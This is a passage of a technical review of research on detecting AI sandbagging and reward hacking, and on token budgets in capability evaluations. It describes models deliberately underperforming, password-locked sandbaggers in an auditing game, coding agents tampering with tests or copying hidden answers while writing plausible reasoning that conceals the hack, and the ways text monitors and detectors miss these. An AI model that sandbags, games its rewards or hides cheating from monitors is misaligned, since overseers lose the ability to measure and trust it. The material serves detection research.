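Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction and gave mostly the same answers as before. Llama-3-8B followed it by shifting towards the middle of the list, rather than by identifying the right answer and avoiding it. It chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

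Some models that failed to score below chance were capable of it. When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3%. The instruction to "deliberately underperform" is vaguer, and a model can follow it by answering carelessly or by favouring one answer position.

Llama's preference for E was for the position, not for the content the benchmark placed there. Cacioli tested this in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), by shuffling the options while keeping the letters in place. Llama chose E on 51.2% of questions with the original order and 49.9% with the new one. With the new order, it got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

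The result was less clear on individual questions. Cacioli had planned to conclude that the model was choosing answers by position if it kept the same letter on more than half the questions after the options moved, but it did so on only 37%. Many of the other answers shifted to a neighbouring letter such as F or G. The model seems to have favoured a region of the list rather than a single letter.

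Token counts would not have revealed this behaviour. Cacioli required each answer to be a single letter with no reasoning, so honest and sandbagged answers were the same length.

Larger models can behave quite differently. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability:

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
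|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not reported |

*Share of questions answered correctly.*

To decide which of these scores are too low to be honest, Gan and colleagues derived a floor. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of questions whose correct answer is option *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share of the model's answers that go to option *i*. If the model's choices don't depend on which answer is correct, its expected score is

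Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ ≥ min *p*ᵢ

A model that doesn't use its knowledge of the answers has the lowest expected score if it always chooses the option that is least often correct. On this test that was D, which was correct 23.7% of the time, so always choosing D would get about 59 of the 250 questions right. A score of 1.2% is three right answers. Claude's 22.4% is within the range of chance, but Gemini's 12.8% is already far below the minimum expected score. At the lowest levels, both models must have used their knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

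Even so, a score below the floor doesn't prove intent. Here the models were obeying a request. An honest model could also score below the floor on trick questions, where a wrong option seems more plausible than the right one. And a model can underperform deliberately while still scoring above the floor. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, its score fell from 96.8% to 32%, with its answers spread over all four letters, so the below-chance test would have missed it.

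Another approach is to compare which questions a model fails. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a naturally weaker model and compared the two at about the same overall accuracy. The trained model solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the weaker model, but did worse on the easiest third. When the researchers pushed its score further down, it chose the letter D in up to 97% of its new errors. Two Llama models trained the same way concentrated their answers on A instead. No naturally weak model in the comparison gave the same letter for more than 30% of its answers.

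These patterns depend on the type of task. When the model had to write structured tool calls instead of choosing a letter, the same training produced errors much like the weaker model's. Agents work mostly through tool calls, so the multiple-choice results may not help much in evaluating them.

### The auditing game

In most of these experiments, the researcher knows in advance which model is sandbagging. An evaluator doesn't, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a blind test at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which of them were sandbagging and on which tasks.

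Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team had trained them to perform worse unless the input contained a hidden password, which let the researchers verify that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag, but Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning and Baobab overused double negatives, habits meant to raise suspicion.

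In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity with probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The blue team wrongly suspected Yew of underperforming on purpose. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team used as its honest reference, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team expected more of a model that size and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Such repetition also uses up tokens and tool calls, so an evaluator who overestimates a model's ability can mistake spending caused by real difficulty for a sign of deliberate underperformance.

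In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply across tasks, which exposed it, and the blue team also became less suspicious of Maple. But the team stopped suspecting Oak, though its suspicion had been correct, because it ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges and training on other tasks didn't help. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

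A later analysis showed that one demonstration from the right task would also have restored Oak's performance. This method can produce false positives, because honest models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and so did the honest reference model on a set of general reasoning tasks. An improvement can also be larger than the ability a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges from training but only 13 from its password, which means much of the gain from training was not hidden ability.

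A developer who wants to know what a model can do may not mind these false positives, because the training reveals a higher level of performance either way. But according to the summary of the game in the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, it still matters whether the model was sandbagging, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. The summary also notes that a perfect demonstration is hard to produce for messy, open-ended tasks, and that outside evaluators often lack permission to train a model.

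Taylor and colleagues list no method that measures response length, token use or time, so the game did not test spending as a detector. But it gives some reason to doubt that spending would have caught Cedar. Cedar had learned to reproduce a weaker model's text closely enough that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, and its answers were probably about as long as the weaker model's.

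The game may have been harder than real cases because the red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in text a monitor could read. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its reasoning. But the game may also have been easier, because such a model might resist the training that unlocked Cedar and Oak.

### Adding noise to a model

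Tice and colleagues propose a test that needs no correct demonstrations. They add small random numbers to a model's parameters and run the evaluation again. This should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the behaviour that holds the score down before it destroys the underlying ability, which would raise the score.

They tried 101 noise levels, from none to enough to make a model incoherent, with five random draws. The measure is the improvement ratio

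φ = *m* / *b*

where *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score with noise. Honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Models that the researchers had told to fail, or had locked with a password, had ratios from 1.18 up to 10.3. Mistral Large, which underperformed after reading the developer's note, went from 66.6% to 100% on the 30 problems, a ratio of about 1.5. In the two noisy versions that got every problem right, the reasoning no longer mentioned the note's incentives.

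Taking the best of so many noisy scores makes any model look better, as it did in the forced-answering experiments. But the honest models went through the same selection, and their ratios stayed low. A bigger weakness is that the ratio depends on the starting score. A model that cuts its score from 100% to 90% can reach a ratio of at most 1.11, which is within the range of the honest models, so the test is best at detecting severe sandbagging.

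Taylor and colleagues later tried a related technique, adding noise to a model's activations, on the auditing game's models. The results were more ambiguous than they had hoped. Noise may also raise the score of an honest model that wasn't performing at its best under the original prompt. In that case, a higher score shows that the model could have done better but not that it was holding back on purpose.

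### A test based on the order of scores

Outsiders who can't alter a model may still learn something from the sequence of its scores. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) works out what an ideal sandbagger would do over 50 safety tests. It treats the tests as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. On each test the agent picks one of five actions, which earns between 0 and 90 points depending on how dangerous the result is. The agent's goal is to earn points, but the evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a limit. If the total stays below the limit, the agent can act freely for another *T*′ steps.

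The value of an action is therefore

expected reward during the tests + P(passing) × *T*′ × μ

where μ is the average number of points per step from the most dangerous action, 78.4 in the simulations. The longer the period of freedom, the more the agent gains by holding back. With a limit of 1,000 points, the simulated agent chose the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tests and then switched mostly to safer ones. An agent that lacked the ability would have scored low from the start.

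Dyer and colleagues use this difference in a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed scores are for an incapable agent and for an ideal sandbagger:

Λ = P(scores | incapable) / P(scores | sandbagging)

A high ratio suggests a lack of ability, and a low ratio suggests sandbagging. In simulations with a limit of 500 points, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly. With a limit of 100, it could become almost useless, because a single extremely dangerous result would use up 90 points. The ideal sandbagger would therefore have to play safe nearly all the time, and its scores would look like those of an agent that can only play safe.

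A test on token counts would have the same weakness, because the likelihood ratio approaches 1 as the sandbagger's token counts approach those of honest failures. It would also need good estimates of how long deliberate and honest failures usually are. Dyer and colleagues had to assume the equivalent for scores, and they tested only simulated agents that followed those assumptions exactly. Their results suggest that evaluators should avoid revealing how strict the limit is, because an agent that believes the limit is lenient has less reason to start hiding its ability at the first test.

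## Using effort to monitor models for cheating

A model can cheat by reward hacking, which means earning its reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Exploiting a loophole is often easier than solving the problem, so a high reward for too little work may be a sign of cheating, although the amount of work is hard to measure.

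### Why trace length doesn't reveal a shortcut

A model can get its answer from a loophole and then write a long, plausible justification for it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that had learned to copy the answer to each mathematics question from the "problem number" printed before it. One question, numbered 0, asked how many carrots a horse could earn by jumping around a chessboard. In its trace, the model worked out a profit of two carrots and then concluded that the horse could earn at most 0. It never mentioned the problem number, so a reader would probably blame the odd ending on bad arithmetic.

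Similarly, coding agents tested in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) submitted code that contained a hack, but their reasoning either omitted it or presented it as legitimate.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tested trace length directly by tracking two models through training, one with a loophole available and one without. Trace length changed in much the same way for both, so it did not show which one was cheating.

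### How TRACE works

Their alternative, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), cuts off the model's reasoning at set percentages of its length and forces an answer at each cut, to find out how early the model could have earned the reward. In mathematics, the model answers five times per cut, and TRACE averages the rewards. In coding, it writes one program per cut, and the reward is usually the share of tests the program passes. TRACE uses the same flawed reward as training, so an answer that exploits the loophole counts as a success.

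The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the trace kept. Here are invented averages for two models:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Honest model | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.27 |

With cuts 20 percentage points apart, the area is 0.2 times the sum of the rewards, counting the first and last at half their value. For the two models this gives

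0.2 × (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.82

0.2 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.27

Both models earn the full reward in the end, so a grader that sees only final answers can't tell them apart.

TRACE's threshold for a suspicious score is the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.35, TRACE would flag the first model here but not the second.

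One of the real examples asks how many irregular triangles have their corners at the corners of a cube. The hint, disguised as the problem number, was 24. The model answered 48 without the hint. When it had the hint, its forced answers matched 24 early in the trace, while in its written reasoning it first reached a different result and then "corrected" it.

### Tests with planted loopholes

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two loopholes in mathematics training and two in coding training. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the answer in disguised form or the grader accepted any negative number. In coding, either the prompt contained a correct solution, with an instruction not to use it, or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else". They trained small models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, until the models with a loophole earned more reward than those without one.

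To find out which responses were hacks, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one. If the model then failed, its original success had depended on the hint. For the grader loopholes, they regraded the answers with a correct grader.

They compared TRACE with text monitors, language models that read the trace and judge whether it shows cheating. The monitors had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for coding, which made them much larger than the models they were checking. The measure was the F1 score,

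F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of flagged responses that really are hacks and *R* is the share of hacks that the monitor flags. TRACE improved on the text monitor by over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in coding.

A harder test used responses from a single model, which could cheat on some questions but not on others. With the disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the text monitor. In coding, TRACE held at 0.6, while the text monitor stayed below 0.1. When only a quarter to a half of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8.

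The negative-number loophole shows how reading the trace can fail to catch cheating. The models learned to reason normally and add a minus sign at the end, which left almost nothing suspicious in the text. But when they were forced to answer partway through their reasoning, their answers were negative from the early cuts onwards.

Text monitors do better when exploiting the loophole takes some work. In one variation, the hint gave a sum such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. All the models still learned the trick, but more slowly, and the large text monitor could catch them because they had to do the sum in the trace. The two methods cover different cases, so a developer would want both.

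Another group, which shares an author with the first, later measured lower scores for TRACE (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*). TRACE's F1 was about 60% on coding and on multiple-choice logic questions. Early in mathematics training, before cheating became common, it was at most 53%. The near-perfect result above came from models that had already learned to use the loophole, so it probably overstates how well TRACE would work as an early warning.

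Their own method reached about 80% on coding and logic. It calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given trace more likely, then sorts traces into two groups by the direction of that change. A person still has to inspect 16 examples from each group to decide which group is cheating, whereas TRACE needs no labels.

### When honest work looks like cheating

TRACE measures effort relative to the length of the trace, so overthinking raises the score. Suppose an honest model can't answer a question before token *m* and always answers it correctly from then on. In a trace of *L* tokens, its score is

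1 − *m*/*L*

A model that needs 1,000 tokens to reach its answer scores 0.2 if it writes 1,250 tokens and 0.8 if it keeps checking until it has written 5,000, even though the work to reach the answer is the same. In this simple case, the TRACE score equals the overthinking ratio. The hypothetical 2,000-token trace used earlier to explain that ratio would have a TRACE score of 0.74, although it involved no cheating.

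An easy or memorised question has the same effect because the model has the answer before it does any reasoning, as with the recall questions in Boppana and colleagues' experiments. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They designed TRACE for tasks that require reasoning, and noticed that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their traces, which may partly explain TRACE's modest score on the logic questions.

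Comparing the model with its earlier self is supposed to correct for this, but does so imperfectly. Training can make a model wordier, which raises its scores on every question. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring the increase on questions known to have no loopholes, but they haven't tested this. The method also assumes that the model didn't cheat before training. If it already copied hints, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss some of the later cheating.

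TRACE also needs reasoning text that it can cut short. With the "else" loophole, the smallest model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so neither TRACE nor a text monitor had anything to examine. Customers of companies that hide the reasoning text can't use TRACE either, because they don't receive that text.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to delay the hack until the end of the trace, which would lower the score without stopping the cheating.

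### Cheating after a lot of work

The idea that cheating takes less effort fits a single question with a planted answer. It fits agents less well, because an agent may try hard to solve a task honestly before it looks for a loophole.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) studied cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly because their tests contradict each other. The researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and built a measure of "task badness" from the difference in the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.6-27B, this measure rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, and fell afterwards. On one task, the model cheated in 97% of runs. When the researchers weakened the signal inside the model, the rate fell to 39%, and in the runs where it didn't cheat, the model kept submitting honest fixes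 until it reached the limit.

This pattern doesn't always hold. GPT-OSS-20B had access to a forbidden function that returned the answer, and in one run it considered using the function only after 23 failures. But its task badness was also high in honest runs that failed, so a high value didn't distinguish cheating from honest failure. On a set of business tasks, Gemma-4-31B usually opened a competitor's file after at most one rejection. The total effort in a cheating run can therefore be large or small, depending on when the agent gives up on solving the task honestly.

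*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It asked seven agents to build prediction models from datasets with an optional shortcut, such as records from the same device in both the training and the test data. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. When a cheating run was compared with an honest run by the same model on the same kind of task, with the same amount of data and the same prompt, the cheating run had accepted more experiments as improvements about 76% of the time. This is the opposite of what you would expect if cheating runs did too little work, although the judges could see the logs, which may have influenced their verdicts.

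Very little work wasn't a sign of cheating either. Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. Its cheating rate was 20.8% over all runs and 46.8% over the runs with at least one experiment, which means that practically all of its cheating came from runs in which it did some work. (Some of the empty runs may have been technical failures.)

Letting a model reason more doesn't reliably make it more honest. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings with loopholes, including a sales job in which the model could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. All six models they compared exploited the loopholes more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. More effort also reduced each model's cheating in at least one setting. The two Claude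 models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at any level of reasoning effort.

In *SpecBench* (2026), measured reward hacking increased with the size of the program an agent had to write, possibly because the number of ways the program's parts can interact grows faster than the number of tests.

### Measuring effort inside the network

Another approach is to measure how much processing each token takes. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction of the next token after each layer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far each provisional prediction is from the final one. A token "settles" at the first layer where the divergence falls to 0.5 or less. If it settles only in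 the last 15% or so of the layers, it counts as a deep-thinking token.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response. With *c*ₜ for the layer at which token *t* settles, *L* for the number of layers and *T* for the number of tokens,

DTR = (number of tokens with *c*ₜ ≥ ⌈0.85*L*⌉) / *T*

In a model with 36 layers, these are the tokens that settle at layer 31 or later. Words like "and" and "is" often settle early, while the number after an equals sign tends to settle late. In one example, the answer "13" settled earlier after it had appeared once. Repeating an answer should therefore affect the ratio less than it affects a token count.

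Chen, Peng and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question from eight model set-ups on four benchmarks. For each set-up and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy. The 32 correlations averaged 0.687, and only two were negative. The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.594.

These figures understate how well response length predicts accuracy. Longer responses were less accurate in 29 of the 32 cases, so preferring short responses would have been nearly as consistent. The three exceptions all came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer responses were more accurate, and a user would need to know this in advance. Each correlation is calculated from only five points. The groups pool responses to different questions, so some of the correlation may reflect how hard the questions are rather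 than how well the model reasoned.

The ratio is still useful for selecting responses. For each question, the researchers generated 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took the most common answer among those. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort scored 94.7% with this method, using about half the tokens needed for a vote among all 48 responses, which scored 92.7%.

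All of this concerns whether answers are right or wrong. Wang, Joshi and colleagues mention the deep-thinking ratio as another measure of effort that might catch cheating, but neither group tested it for that. A model that copies an answer might produce few deep-thinking tokens, but so might an honest model writing routine text. Calculating the ratio also requires access to the internal state of every layer, which customers of commercial models don't get.

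With that kind of access, a developer can also train a monitor on cheating directly, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *HACKTRACE* with 173,561 labelled coding runs from Qwen3-8B. They compared cheating and honest runs on the same problem, so the monitor couldn't succeed by recognising problems that are easy to exploit. On average, it ranked a cheating run above an honest one 99.7% of the time. When used as a penalty in training, the monitor cut the share of passing solutions that were cheats from 82–91% to 1–5%, and it stayed accurate as the model changed. But nearly all the cheating came from prompts that invited it. Without such a prompt, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs, so there is less evidence about cheating that a model starts on its own.

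### What token counts can do in deployment

A company that runs agents usually has their token counts and tool calls, and often little else. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tested how well a small detector could catch cheating from actions alone. They trained it on agents' command-line work. With the agents' reasoning text, it caught 83% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. A version trained only on the task description, tool calls and terminal output caught 23%. The hacks it missed mostly looked like ordinary browsing through files.

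Stronger models catch more cheating from the agents' actions alone. GPT-5.4 and two other large models, acting as judges on a slightly different set of runs, caught 44% of the cheating runs when the agents' messages were hidden. The judges could still read the full text of every command. A count of tool calls contains much less information, so it is unlikely to do as well.

Token counts are more useful for noticing changes. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a safety guide for an AI agent, describes an attack in which malicious add-ons made the agent repeatedly retry failed steps. Token use rose to six or seven times the normal level, and to about nine times in the worst case.

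An alarm could catch this attack, but only if it compares the run with others from the same model, task, effort setting and harness. If the logarithm of token use follows a normal distribution with the spread that Smékal measured, a factor of 1.34, about one honest run in 110 uses at least twice the typical amount, and practically none uses six times the typical amount. An alarm set at three or four times the typical amount would then catch the attack with few false alarms, although extreme runs like those that Bai and colleagues recorded would still cause some.

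Small reductions in token use are much harder to spot. If cheating cut token use by 30%, about one honest run in nine would be at least as short as a typical cheating run. Smaller changes are easier to detect in averages. Over 50 runs of the same kind, a 20% rise in typical use would be more than four standard errors from a well-measured baseline. That would give the company reason to look for a cause, which might be an attack, a new model version or a change in the default effort setting.

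For a task that nobody has run before, the baseline has to be a forecast. On a set of search tasks for GPT-5.4, even the trained forecaster from Ouyang and colleagues made predictions before the run that were off by 34,200 tokens on average. If an alarm went off at smaller differences than that, most of its alerts would come from forecasting errors.

After a monitor flags a run, someone has to read it, and comparing it with other runs helps. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced a benchmark also called TRACE, which is unrelated to the method above. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks in the benchmark when it saw one run at a time, and 63% when it could compare several.

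### Whether longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Many monitors read the trace, and some evidence suggests that shorter traces reveal less. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested eight ways of changing how Qwen3-4B reasons, several of them meant to save tokens, on questions that contained a misleading cue. Longer responses were more likely to mention that the cue had influenced the answer (correlation 0.629). But methods that shorten reasoning also change it in other ways, so length itself may not be the cause.

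*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding Gemma model, even though it wrote shorter traces on every test.

In the most informative experiment, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three models to be brief, then checked what a monitor could still detect (*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*). They added something to the input that could sway the answer, such as evidence of the user's political views or a sentence claiming that most doctors choose option D. The monitor, a second model, read only the trace and had to tell whether the addition had changed the answer.

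For the users' views, the monitoring score never fell by more than 0.08, even though traces became up to 70% shorter. The score reflects both catching real influence and clearing answers that weren't influenced. For the misleading medical claims, the trained models also lost little, except at the tightest budget, 512 tokens, where the score fell by more than 0.2 on all three models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

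How much shorter a model's traces had become than its traces before training predicted these losses, with a correlation of 0.68. The number of tokens didn't explain them. Olmo3-7B on the tightest budget wrote longer traces than a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a different method, but it scored 0.49 and the Qwen model scored 0.83. A developer who wants to know whether brevity has made a model harder to monitor should therefore compare it with its own earlier version, as TRACE does, rather than with a different model that writes more.

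The heavily shortened traces hid the misleading claim's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the claim, and the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of the responses that went along with it, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the claim but presented it as agreement with its own medical reasoning, writing for example that "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". A monitor that searched the trace for the claim would find it, but would see no sign that the claim had decided the answer.

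## Token budgets, costs and forecasts of capability

Unfinished runs make it harder to judge models' current or future capabilities from spending figures. Evaluators have to stop an agent at some point, and they usually count a run that reaches its token budget as a failure.

### What a stopped run shows

If an agent reaches a limit of 10 million tokens without solving a task, the evaluator learns only that 10 million tokens were not enough under those conditions. The agent might have finished after another million, or never. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. A medical trial also produces censored data if it ends while some patients are still alive, because the researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long.

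Treating censored runs as ordinary measurements underestimates how many tokens a task needs. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a limit of 10 million tokens. Two runs succeed, one after 3 million tokens and the other after 6 million, and the limit stops the other three. The successful runs average 4.5 million tokens. Counting each stopped run as 10 million gives an average of 7.8 million, which is still too low because those runs needed more than 10 million. The median is safer. It is above 10 million because three of the five runs are, though the data don't show how far above.

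When runs have different limits, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics can combine them. It estimates the share of runs still unsolved after *t* tokens as

*U*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

The product covers every token count up to *t* at which a run succeeded. *d*ᵢ is the number of runs that succeeded at that count, and *n*ᵢ is the number still going just before it. Suppose five runs have a limit of 5 million tokens and another five have a limit of 20 million. One run with the lower limit succeeds at 2 million, and three with the higher limit succeed at 4, 8 and 16 million. The raw success rate is 40%, but the formula gives

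*U*(20 million) = (1 − 1/10)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/3) = 0.4

so about 60% of runs would succeed with 20 million tokens. The third factor has a 4 in it because the lower limit has removed four runs by then, and four others are still going.

The method assumes that a stopped run had the same chance of succeeding later as the runs that continued. This is reasonable if a fixed limit ended the run, but not if the agent gave up or the evaluator stopped a run that looked hopeless. A sandbagging agent might also fail however high the limit is.

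### How scores rise with the budget

McFadyen and colleagues dealt with the problem by setting generous limits and recording when each run succeeded. If run *i* first reaches its best score *s*ᵢ after κᵢ tokens, its credit at a budget of *t* tokens is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

Averaging this over all runs gives a curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues used it to estimate how much each benchmark's usual limit had been hiding:

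| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the experiment | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

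The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain on each benchmark, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the table uses the highest published token limits. Some TerminalBench evaluations stop at under a million tokens, and their scores fall short by far more than 1.3 points.

On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens barely improved performance. Some of its questions are much harder than others, but extra tokens don't help with the hard ones, so the number of tokens a model uses on a question there is a poor measure of how hard the question is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

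An evaluator can also check whether a curve was still rising when the run ended. The measure is the gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted to points per tenfold increase:

*g* = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A score that rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million is growing at about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens (1.5/log₁₀ 2). McFadyen and colleagues counted anything below 1 point as weak growth. All six models on TerminalBench exceeded that threshold, as did all ten on a set of hacking challenges, so those scores are lower limits on what the models can do.

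A flat curve does not always mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the curves of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached its limit, but Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps.

The curves also depend on what counts as success. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run and got credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it didn't. Part of the benefit of a larger budget is therefore more guesses. Estimating performance at a low budget from a long run also assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with the smaller budget, but an agent that knows its limit might answer sooner.

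Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in the analysis, and on four of the six they used fewer output tokens per solved task. But a newer model that uses fewer tokens on the same tasks can still have a higher average if it also solves harder ones. Suppose an older model solves only task A, with 1 million tokens, and a newer one solves A with 0.6 million and a harder task B with 5 million. The average per solved task rises from 1 million to 2.8 million, although the newer model uses fewer tokens on the only task both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing models on tasks that all of them had solved, and found similar reductions in token use.

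### The fewest tokens any agent needed

If several agents have solved a task, the lowest token count among the successful runs is a better measure of its difficulty than the average over all runs. The average includes tokens from failed attempts, wrong leads, needless checks and the extra text that wordy models produce. The lowest count is an amount that has been enough to solve the task. It resembles the minimum sufficient budget, but it covers a whole group of agents and includes all tokens, not just reasoning tokens.

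AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an analysis from 2026, compares this minimum with human time on 211 software tasks from the research organisation METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking challenges. The software data came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the hacking data from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In both sets the minimum followed a power law,

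fewest tokens ∝ (human time)^*a*

with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling human time therefore multiplies the minimum by 1.6 to 2, and an eight-hour task needs 4.3 to 8 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

This result is compatible with the weak relation that Bai and colleagues found between token use and expert ratings on SWE-bench. Their ratings came in a few broad bands, whereas the tasks here range from minutes to many hours. A trend is visible over such a wide range even though many tasks lie well above or below it.

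AISI also estimates, in round numbers, that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These figures are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than the fitted law. With *a* = 1, if a one-minute task needs 5,000 tokens, the law gives 300,000 for a one-hour task, not millions.

The minimum also depends on how many agents have tried. Suppose successful runs on a task typically take 1 million tokens and vary by a factor of 2 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The lowest token count among five successes will typically be about 450,000, and among a hundred about 180,000. The task seems to get easier just because more agents attempted it. Agents also succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so the minimum for a short task usually comes from more successes. This makes short tasks seem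 to need fewer tokens than they do, and makes the power law look steeper than it is.

Leaving out unsolved tasks makes token use seem to rise more slowly with task length than it does. Imagine three tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and for which the best agent needs 20, 60 and 300 million tokens. With a limit of 100 million, the agent solves only the first two, so the recorded average is 40 million instead of 127 million. Few short tasks reach the limit, so their average changes little. A forecaster can reduce the error by recording the third task as "more than 100 million" instead of dropping it.

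One odd run can also set the minimum, for instance if an agent had memorised the solution or found a loophole that nobody noticed. It isn't clear which of these errors is largest, so the true exponent could be above or below AISI's range.

AISI interprets the trend as evidence that the work a task requires sets a floor, and that wasteful agents aren't the only cause. That seems plausible for now, but the floor isn't fixed. Newer models are already cheaper on many of the same tasks, and AISI expects the floor may move further. The trend also covers only software and hacking.

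A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Around 8% of AISI's hacking challenges needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. An evaluator with a limit of 5 million would have recorded all of these as beyond the models' ability.

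### Measuring difficulty in human time

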